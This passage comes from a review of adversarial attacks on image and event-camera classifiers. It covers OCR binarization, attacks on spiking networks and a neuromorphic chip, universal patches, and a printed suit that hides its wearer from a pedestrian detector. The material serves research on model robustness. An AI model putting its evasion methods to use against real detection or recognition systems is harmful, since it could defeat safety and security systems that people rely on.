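They also made adversarial images using a fifth network and tested them on these four. On IFHCDB, the PGD images left MobileNet with 85% accuracy but reduced MnasNet's accuracy to 4%.

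On AHCD, random noise cut ShuffleNet's accuracy to 3.57%, no better than guessing among the 28 letters of the Arabic alphabet. Noise that does this without any search for weak points must be strong, which is hard to reconcile with El Khayati and colleagues' claim that the changes are almost imperceptible. They do not report the strength of the noise, the number of changed pixels or the number of queries, so nobody can compare their attacks with SCAR for the same number of changed pixels and queries.

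The 11.4% for Pixle on SqueezeNet also looks odd beside the 92.1% for random noise on the same network and letters. The paper suggests that this network generalises better on some kinds of data, but a fault in that run of the attack seems at least as likely.

### Which readers still binarize

Binarization was once a standard first step in text recognition. Yousefi, Soheili and colleagues (2015), in *Binarization-free OCR for historical documents using LSTM networks*, described it as part of "almost any typical OCR system". They proposed training a network on greyscale images of text lines instead, because thresholding can break or deform characters in old, stained documents.

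Tesseract now binarizes a page to find the lines of text, then cuts those lines out of the original image and passes their grey or colour pixels to its network. In the August 2023 GitHub discussion *fix failure to OCR*, a contributor took this for a bug and proposed giving the network the binarized pixels instead. Stefan Weil, one of Tesseract's maintainers, replied that the design was intentional, since a network can ideally learn to handle noise and may even read grey images better. When he tried the proposed change on a newspaper page, Tesseract read some lines better and others worse.

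The contributor became concerned after Tesseract misread the number 11 in a picture from a wildlife camera. He blamed almost invisible noise in the background, far from the characters, and compared it to adversarial input. A threshold would have removed that noise, but on other pages it would also remove detail the network can use.

Balkanski and colleagues chose to restrict their Tesseract experiment to flips, although the software also accepts greyscale images. Their results still hold, because a black-and-white image is also a valid greyscale image. But an attacker can use greys as well, so the number of flips needed does not fully measure Tesseract's robustness.

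Some commercial readers still binarize images, but their documentation doesn't make clear whether the network receives the binarized version. According to Aspose's *Binarization*, part of the manual for a current text-recognition library, the engine "always uses black and white images to detect text". Here "detect" could mean reading the characters or, as in Tesseract, only locating them. ABBYY's *How Adaptive Binarization and background filtering is working in OCR technologies* describes software that chooses separate binarization settings for each region of a page. An attacker might be able to move the threshold in such software by changing the brightness of the surrounding paper, without touching the letters, but none of the studies described here tried this.

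Users can also binarize pages themselves. Rescribe, a group that digitizes books, says in *An Introduction to Binarisation* that it generally does this before sending pages to a text reader, and that it has greatly improved its results. The reader then receives only black and white pixels, whatever kind of image it was designed to read.

DeepSeek-OCR takes colour images, and its pipeline, as the August study describes it, has no binarization step. The public evidence that cheque-processing systems binarize images is old. Balkanski and colleagues cite a 2012 survey for it. They don't name the products they attacked, so outsiders can't check whether the current versions still binarize images.

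## Recordings from event cameras and tests on a chip

Results on small still images may not carry over to event-camera recordings, which have far more pixels and an order in time. The most direct comparison is in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, which tested the same four attacks on recordings of still digits (N-MNIST), of people making hand gestures (DVS-Gesture) and of photographs moved across a screen (CIFAR10-DVS).

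### From digits to gestures

The tests on gestures and photographs used the same set-up as those on N-MNIST (100 recordings of ten frames each), with a different network for each dataset. The table gives the success rate without a flip limit, then the median number of flips among the successes:

| | N-MNIST | DVS-Gesture | CIFAR10-DVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 99.6% | 95.1% | 78.2% |
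| Liang and colleagues | 91%, 1,162 | 100%, 7,586.5 | 100%, 2,191 |
| GSAttack | 91%, 2,905 | 71%, 8,521.5 | 65%, 8,741 |
| SpikeFool | 97%, 356 | 69%, 1,908 | 100%, 491 |
| SDA | 100%, 171 | 100%, 769.5 | 100%, 303 |

SpikeFool succeeded more often than Liang and colleagues' attack on N-MNIST (97% against 91%) but much less often on gestures (69% against 100%). The difference of six recordings on N-MNIST could be due to chance, but the difference of 31 on gestures is too large to be due to chance.

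With a limit of 800 flips, the attacks rank in the same order on all three datasets. These are the success rates with whichever surrogate gradient suited each attack best:

| | N-MNIST | DVS-Gesture | CIFAR10-DVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDA | 99% | 52% | 82% |
| SpikeFool | 93% | 16% | 70% |
| Liang and colleagues | 34% | 2% | 4% |
| GSAttack | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Results on N-MNIST predict which attack works best on gestures only when few pixels can be flipped. With no limit, the attack of Liang and colleagues can reach 100% success on gestures by changing four times as many pixels as SpikeFool.

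That attack probably did better on gestures than on N-MNIST because its gradients vanished less often. At the recommended setting, one round of its random flips would change about 16,384 pixels of a gesture recording, more than twice the median, so a typical success can't have included such a round. In their own tests, Liang and colleagues found zero gradients for 41 of about 500 CIFAR10-DVS recordings, compared with 130 for N-MNIST.

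The same tests show that results on one dataset can be misleading about a network's robustness. Training with cross-entropy made most targeted attacks on N-MNIST fail, but it lowered their success rate on CIFAR10-DVS only from 86.4% to 83.0%.

Whether gestures are harder to attack than digits depends on how one counts. SDA's medians, as shares of the input, are:

- N-MNIST: 171 / 23,120 = 0.74%
- DVS-Gesture: 769.5 / 327,680 = 0.23%
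- CIFAR10-DVS: 303 / 327,680 = 0.09%

Attacking a gesture takes 4.5 times as many flips as attacking a digit, but those flips make up only a third as large a share of the input. The number of flips better reflects the attacker's work. Gestures and CIFAR10-DVS recordings have inputs of the same size, so both measures give the same ratio between them, and gestures take 2.5 times as many flips. Even this difference may be due more to the networks than to the recordings, because the CIFAR10-DVS network misclassified one clean recording in five and probably had lower confidence in its correct answers too.

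### The same gestures, other networks

Büchel and colleagues had reported a very different result for SpikeFool on the same gesture dataset:

| | SDA paper | SpikeFool paper |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the recording | Whole | 200 milliseconds |
| Frames | 10 | 20 |
| Network | VGG-style, leaky units | Small LeNet-5, non-leaky units |
| Accuracy without an attack | 95.1% | 84.2% |
| SpikeFool's success rate | 69% | 99.87% |
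| SpikeFool's median flips | 1,908 | 200 |

In their tests, attacks on gestures needed fewer flips than attacks on N-MNIST digits (200 against 256), but in the later tests they needed more than five times as many (1,908 against 356). The dataset alone therefore doesn't determine how hard an attack is, or even whether gestures are harder to attack than digits.

SpikeFool's settings explain only part of the gap. Büchel and colleagues varied λ, which trades sparsity against reliability, and no value they tested came near a 69% success rate or 1,908 flips. With λ at 1, 2 and 3, the median was 116, 200 and 311 flips, and the success rate was 97.6%, 99.87% and 100%.

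Leakage is a more promising explanation. The SDA paper trained four networks on CIFAR10-DVS that differ in τ, the share of its potential that a unit keeps from one time step to the next. Both attacks fooled all four networks on every recording, so failures don't distort the medians:

| τ | Accuracy | SpikeFool, median flips | SDA, median flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.5% | 896.5 | 402 |
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 491 | 303 |
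| 0.75 | 78.0% | 271 | 152.5 |
| 1 (no leak) | 76.9% | 253 | 105.5 |

Fooling a network without a leak took about half as many flips as fooling one with τ = 0.5, the value in the gesture test. This makes sense because the effect of a false event soon fades in a leaky network. Büchel and colleagues used non-leaky units because their chip has them.

The number of frames matters even more. The same paper divided the CIFAR10-DVS recordings into 5, 10 and 20 frames and trained a network for each:

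| Frames | Accuracy | SpikeFool | SDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76.5% | 100%, 230 flips | 100%, 86.5 flips |
| 10 | 78.2% | 100%, 491 flips | 100%, 303 flips |
| 20 | 82.4% | 72%, 2,705 flips | 89%, 2,570 flips |

From 5 to 20 frames, the number of pixels rises fourfold and SDA's median thirtyfold, probably in part because each pixel can record only one event. In a long frame, many real events at the same location and polarity are merged into one, so a single false event counts for as much as all of them. Shorter frames preserve more of the real events, which the attacker then has to outweigh. The networks for shorter frames were also more accurate, which may account for some of the increase.

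Coarse frames help the defender by removing small shifts in time. In *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property*, Dipu, Miah and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that moves events only between fine time bins within the same longer window, keeping their location and polarity. A classifier that receives only the count for each window gets exactly the same input before and after the attack. It still identified 93.8% of clean gestures correctly, so it lost little by ignoring the fine timing.

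Classifiers that did use the fine timing differed enormously. Dipu and colleagues moved up to 10% of the events in each gesture and attacked four networks:

| Network | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Convolutional spiking network | 81.6% |
| Spiking residual network | 34.1% |
| Transformer | 51.0% |
| GRU, a recurrent network | 98.7% |

The paper also gives 93.4% for the first network, apparently from a different run. Random moves fooled each network on fewer than 9% of the gestures. With the same dataset and budget, the success rate ranged from a third to nearly all across the networks. These networks received counts instead of strictly binary frames, but there is no obvious reason why architecture would matter less with binary input.

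Training can also make gestures harder to attack. Büchel and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for any difference between a network's output on an original recording and on an attacked one:

| Strength of the penalty | Accuracy | SpikeFool's success rate | Median flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.2% | 98.2% | 438 |
| 0.01 | 81.4% | 98.8% | 511 |
| 0.05 | 75.3% | 97.7% | 1,434 |
| 0.1 | 73.2% | 95.5% | 1,316 |

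The stronger penalties tripled the number of flips SpikeFool needed and lowered accuracy by four to six points. They barely reduced the success rate, but SpikeFool had no flip limit here. With a limit of 800 flips, the difference might have been large. The network without any penalty took 438 flips to fool, more than twice the 200 in the main test, which is further evidence that the result for one gesture network doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

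### 777 gestures on a chip

Büchel and colleagues also ran adversarially altered gesture recordings on Speck2b, a prototype SynSense chip with 327,000 artificial neurons. They describe this as the first demonstration of adversarial examples on neuromorphic hardware. Four of the five authors worked at IBM or SynSense.

A simulation works through a recording in time steps, while the chip processes each event as it arrives. The researchers therefore had to convert the attack from one form to the other:

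1. Divide each 200-millisecond gesture into 100 frames of 2 milliseconds and compute an attack with SpikeFool in simulation.
2. Compare the original and attacked frames to find the events that the attack added.
3. Insert these events into the original list, with a time, location and polarity for each.
4. Send the list to the chip through a controller that releases every event at its proper time.

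They ignored any events that the attack had removed. SpikeFool rarely removes events, so this probably cost little.

For 777 randomly chosen gestures, the attack succeeded 93.28% of the time in simulation and 88.05% on the chip. The difference, about 40 recordings, is too large to be due to chance. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of recordings out of 777, so the rates may cover only the gestures that the network classified correctly before the attack. The paper doesn't give the chip's accuracy on clean gestures, so it's unclear whether the chip would have misclassified some of these recordings without the attack.

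Büchel and colleagues suggest several causes for the gap. The chip stores weights in only 8 bits, it drops events when too many arrive at once, and the conversion from frames to a list loses information. Events that arrive almost together can also change order. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not lower accuracy on clean gestures in simulation, so the dropped and reordered events may matter more, but no experiment separates the causes.

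The larger drop in SpikeFool's success rate occurred in simulation, before the chip was involved. The rate fell from 99.87% of gestures with 20 frames to 93.28% with 100. Büchel and colleagues attribute this to the finer timing, which the chip requires because it doesn't work in steps. The median successful attack on the chip changed the number of events by 903, or 9.3%, compared with 200 flips at the coarser timing. The number of frames rose fivefold and the number of changes 4.5-fold, which fits the explanation that shorter frames preserve more real events for the attacker to outweigh. The chip's network also differed slightly, because the hardware doesn't support one type of layer, and SpikeFool ran with a larger minimum step.

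The input in the chip tests may not have been strictly binary either, because SpikeFool could raise the count in a time bin up to the highest count in the original recording. In the other tests, the count was limited to 1.

The chip has a built-in event camera, but the attacked recordings came from a file, so the test did not cover the camera. It does show that the attacks still work when the hardware after the camera is imprecise.

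### Patches that work on any gesture

SpikeFool computes a new set of changes for every recording, which an attacker can't do in real time. Büchel and colleagues therefore also computed adversarial patches. A patch is a fixed pattern of events in a small area, meant to make the network classify any gesture as a chosen one. For each target gesture, they added a patch to training recordings at random positions and adjusted it by gradient descent until the network classified the recordings as the target with high confidence. The patches lasted 200 milliseconds and had a timing precision of 0.5 milliseconds.

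As a baseline, they made random patches of the same size, in which every pixel had a 50% chance of firing at each time step. The table shows how often each patch produced its target label:

| Target | Computed, simulation | Computed, chip | Random, simulation | Random, chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand clap | 90.3% | 94.0% | 18.8% | 43% |
| Right-hand wave | 99.0% | 89.0% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| Left-hand wave | 89.8% | 94.1% | 77.0% | 72.2% |
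| Right hand clockwise | 87.3% | 81.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Right hand counterclockwise | 79.7% | 65.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Left hand clockwise | 49.7% | 35.9% | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| Left hand counterclockwise | 51.5% | 43.8% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Arm roll | 63.6% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Air drum | 79.1% | 82.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Air guitar | 92.3% | 87.3% | 12.6% | 0% |
| Other | 64.7% | 66.8% | 16.6% | 17.7% |

The computed patches had an average success rate of 77% in simulation and 68% on the chip, compared with about 20% for random patches in both. The advantage is clearest for circling hands and air drums, where random patches almost never worked. It is much smaller for the two waves, because a random burst of events in the right place produced the label at least 72% of the time.

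Position explains much of this, because the network relied heavily on where in the image a gesture took place. When Büchel and colleagues moved a patch away from the area of its gesture, the network usually returned the gesture associated with the new position. The random patches' success rates in simulation add up to about 210%. That would be impossible if the same patch in the same place had been used for every target, so their placement must have differed too. A network that recognised gestures anywhere in the image might resist these patches better.

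The arm-roll patch's success rate fell from 63.6% in simulation to 5.0% on the chip. Most of the patch's events came in a burst at the start of the recording, and the chip could not process them all. The remaining events looked more like a hand clap, which takes place in the same central area. This patch accounts for more than half of the average drop between simulation and chip. Without it, the average success rates are 78% in simulation and 74% on the chip. Büchel and colleagues suggest limiting the number of events in a patch so that the chip can process every one.

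The patches add far more events than SpikeFool does. A pixel that fires in half of the 0.5-millisecond time steps produces about 200 events in 200 milliseconds, so five such pixels in a random patch would exceed the 903 events of SpikeFool's median attack on the chip. An activity monitor would be much more likely to detect the patches.

### Editing the signal or changing the scene

Büchel and colleagues meant their patches to imitate a flashing light in front of the camera, but they inserted the events into recordings. All the attacks on recordings described so far assume that the attacker can edit the signal after the sensor has produced it. Ren, Yang and Wu (2026) also attack event data in *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event Streams*. They spread changes over neighbouring events in space and time, and report 100% success on several recognition benchmarks.

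Some edits could not be made from outside the camera. In one set of tests by Dipu and colleagues, the success rate on gestures was 51.9% counting only attacks that shifted events by at most 200 milliseconds on average, and other successful attacks used longer shifts. A lamp cannot make a moving hand trigger events a fifth of a second late, and Dipu and colleagues state that their attack is digital. When they allowed each event to move by only one fine time bin, the success rate fell to 34.7% on the convolutional spiking network but stayed at 98.7% on the GRU. Even such small shifts would require access to the data.

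An attacker outside the camera can only change the light that reaches it. A pixel reports an event when the logarithm of its brightness has changed by more than a threshold θ. Suppose θ = 0.2, white paper reflects 80% of the light and black ink 5%. When an edge between them crosses a pixel, the number of events is

ln(0.80 / 0.05) / 0.2 ≈ 13.9, or 13 complete events.

The attacker can't produce just one event at one pixel, because a moving edge triggers events along its whole path, at times that depend on its speed.

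Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, designed clothing within these limits. Their target was RVT, a network that draws boxes around pedestrians in event recordings, and the aim was to make it miss the wearer. They describe the study as the first of physical attacks on event-based vision. The attack has four steps:

1. Generate a grid of grey values and threshold it at 0.5, which gives a pattern of black and white blocks.
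2. Wrap the pattern around a three-dimensional model of a person and animate it with motion-capture data.
3. Convert the resulting video into events with a simulator that has a fixed threshold of 0.2.
4. Run the detector and use gradients to adjust the grid so that the detector's confidence falls.

This white-box attack uses a straight-through gradient for the thresholding in the first step. The pixels that the attacker flips are squares of cloth. The detector receives event counts, which may exceed 1.

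In simulation, the best pattern hid the pedestrian in 63.1% of sequences, compared with 4.7% for a random pattern and 1.2% for plain white. Covering only the legs worked in 21.9% of sequences, and covering only the upper body in 4.7%. Legs may matter more because their swinging triggers many events.

Lin and colleagues then printed the pattern on paper, cut and assembled it into a suit, and filmed people wearing it with an event camera. The results depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the detector discards a box:

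| Confidence threshold | Printed suit, indoors | Two sets of ordinary clothes, indoors | Printed suit, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% and 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 2.1% | 0% and 0% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 0% and 0% | 21.6% |
| 0.25 | 74.3% | 4.3% and 0% | 46.0% |

The indoor result at 0.25 is good evidence that a pattern computed in simulation can work through a real lens and sensor. The outdoor result is weaker evidence because no one wore ordinary clothes outdoors for comparison. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower rate outdoors to moving backgrounds and changing light, but those conditions could also have made the detector miss people even without the suit.

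At a threshold of 0.001 the detector keeps almost every box, however doubtful, so the 0% at that setting does not mean that a low threshold is a good defence. Its average precision, which also takes false alarms into account, was 0.0% for the printed suit indoors at every threshold. The detector found the wearer in each sequence, but among so many false or higher-scoring boxes that its output was close to useless.

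The detector was also weak without an attack. Its average precision on ordinary clothes indoors was 14.5% and 18.0% at a threshold of 0.25, compared with 50.5% for plain white clothing in simulation. It had been trained on traffic recordings from a different camera. A detector trained for the camera and room used in the test might be harder to fool.

Attackers can use light sources as well as cloth. *Flashy Backdoor* (2024) shone an ordinary flashlight and a red laser pointer at an event camera in short pulses. The laser produced the same pattern of events from different positions and distances, while a flashlight's beam spreads and weakens. This was a backdoor attack, in which the attacker has tampered with the training data so that the network reacts to a particular signal. The result shows that an attacker can reliably deliver a pattern of light to the sensor, but not that such a pattern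 would fool a network trained on clean data. None of the studies described here tested that with a real lamp.

### What a still digit leaves out

An attacker who has found seven flips that fool a digit classifier can submit the same file again and get the same wrong answer, but two recordings of the same gesture are never identical, because the hand follows a slightly different path and the sensor adds noise. In *Noise2Params* (2026), a camera pointed at motionless scenes in a dark room still reported events. One scene was lit by a battery-powered bulb to rule out flicker, and the event rates were similar under both kinds of light. SpikeFool and SDA compute their changes for one exact recording, and neither paper tested those changes on another recording of the gesture. Only the patches and the printed suit had to work on recordings that the attacker had not seen.

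Adding random noise does not necessarily protect the classifier, though. Büchel and colleagues noticed that SpikeFool often adds events in small clusters at key places, and they suggest this is because their networks already tolerate scattered noise. For the same reason, a little extra noise might not undo the effect of a cluster.

An attacker can choose when to change a recording as well as where. In one CIFAR10-DVS recording, SDA made the network classify a ship as an airplane by changing 0.05% of the pixels, all in the first two of ten frames. The network apparently relied mostly on those frames. SpikeFool tended to make its changes near the start of N-MNIST recordings, but this tendency was weaker on gestures, where the network had learned to use the order of events. To target the start of a recording, an attacker outside the camera would have to know when it begins.

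After an event, a pixel in a real sensor can't report another for a short refractory period, which was 79 microseconds in the camera used for *Noise2Params*. This is far shorter than the 2-millisecond bins of the chip test, so it wouldn't stop an attacker from adding one event per bin. Being unable to delete events may not be a serious handicap either, since the attacks on the chip succeeded 88% of the time by only adding events.

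Being unable to place events freely is a much bigger handicap. SpikeFool can add a single event at a chosen pixel in a chosen bin, while a lamp or a printed edge triggers whole groups of events. Büchel and colleagues could test this restriction in simulation by allowing SpikeFool to add only groups of events that a small flashing light would produce. The number of groups needed would be a better guide to attacks on real cameras than the 200 single flips are.

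Some single-photon cameras also produce binary images, recording only whether each pixel detected any light during a very short exposure. Many systems that recognise people by their gait reduce each video frame to a black-and-white silhouette. None of the studies described here tests attacks on either kind of image. A person trying to fool a gait system could change the silhouette only along its outline, with loose clothing or a bag. SCAR is also restricted to borders, but clothing or a bag would flip hundreds of neighbouring pixels together, so results from flipping seven separate pixels in images of digits offer little guidance.
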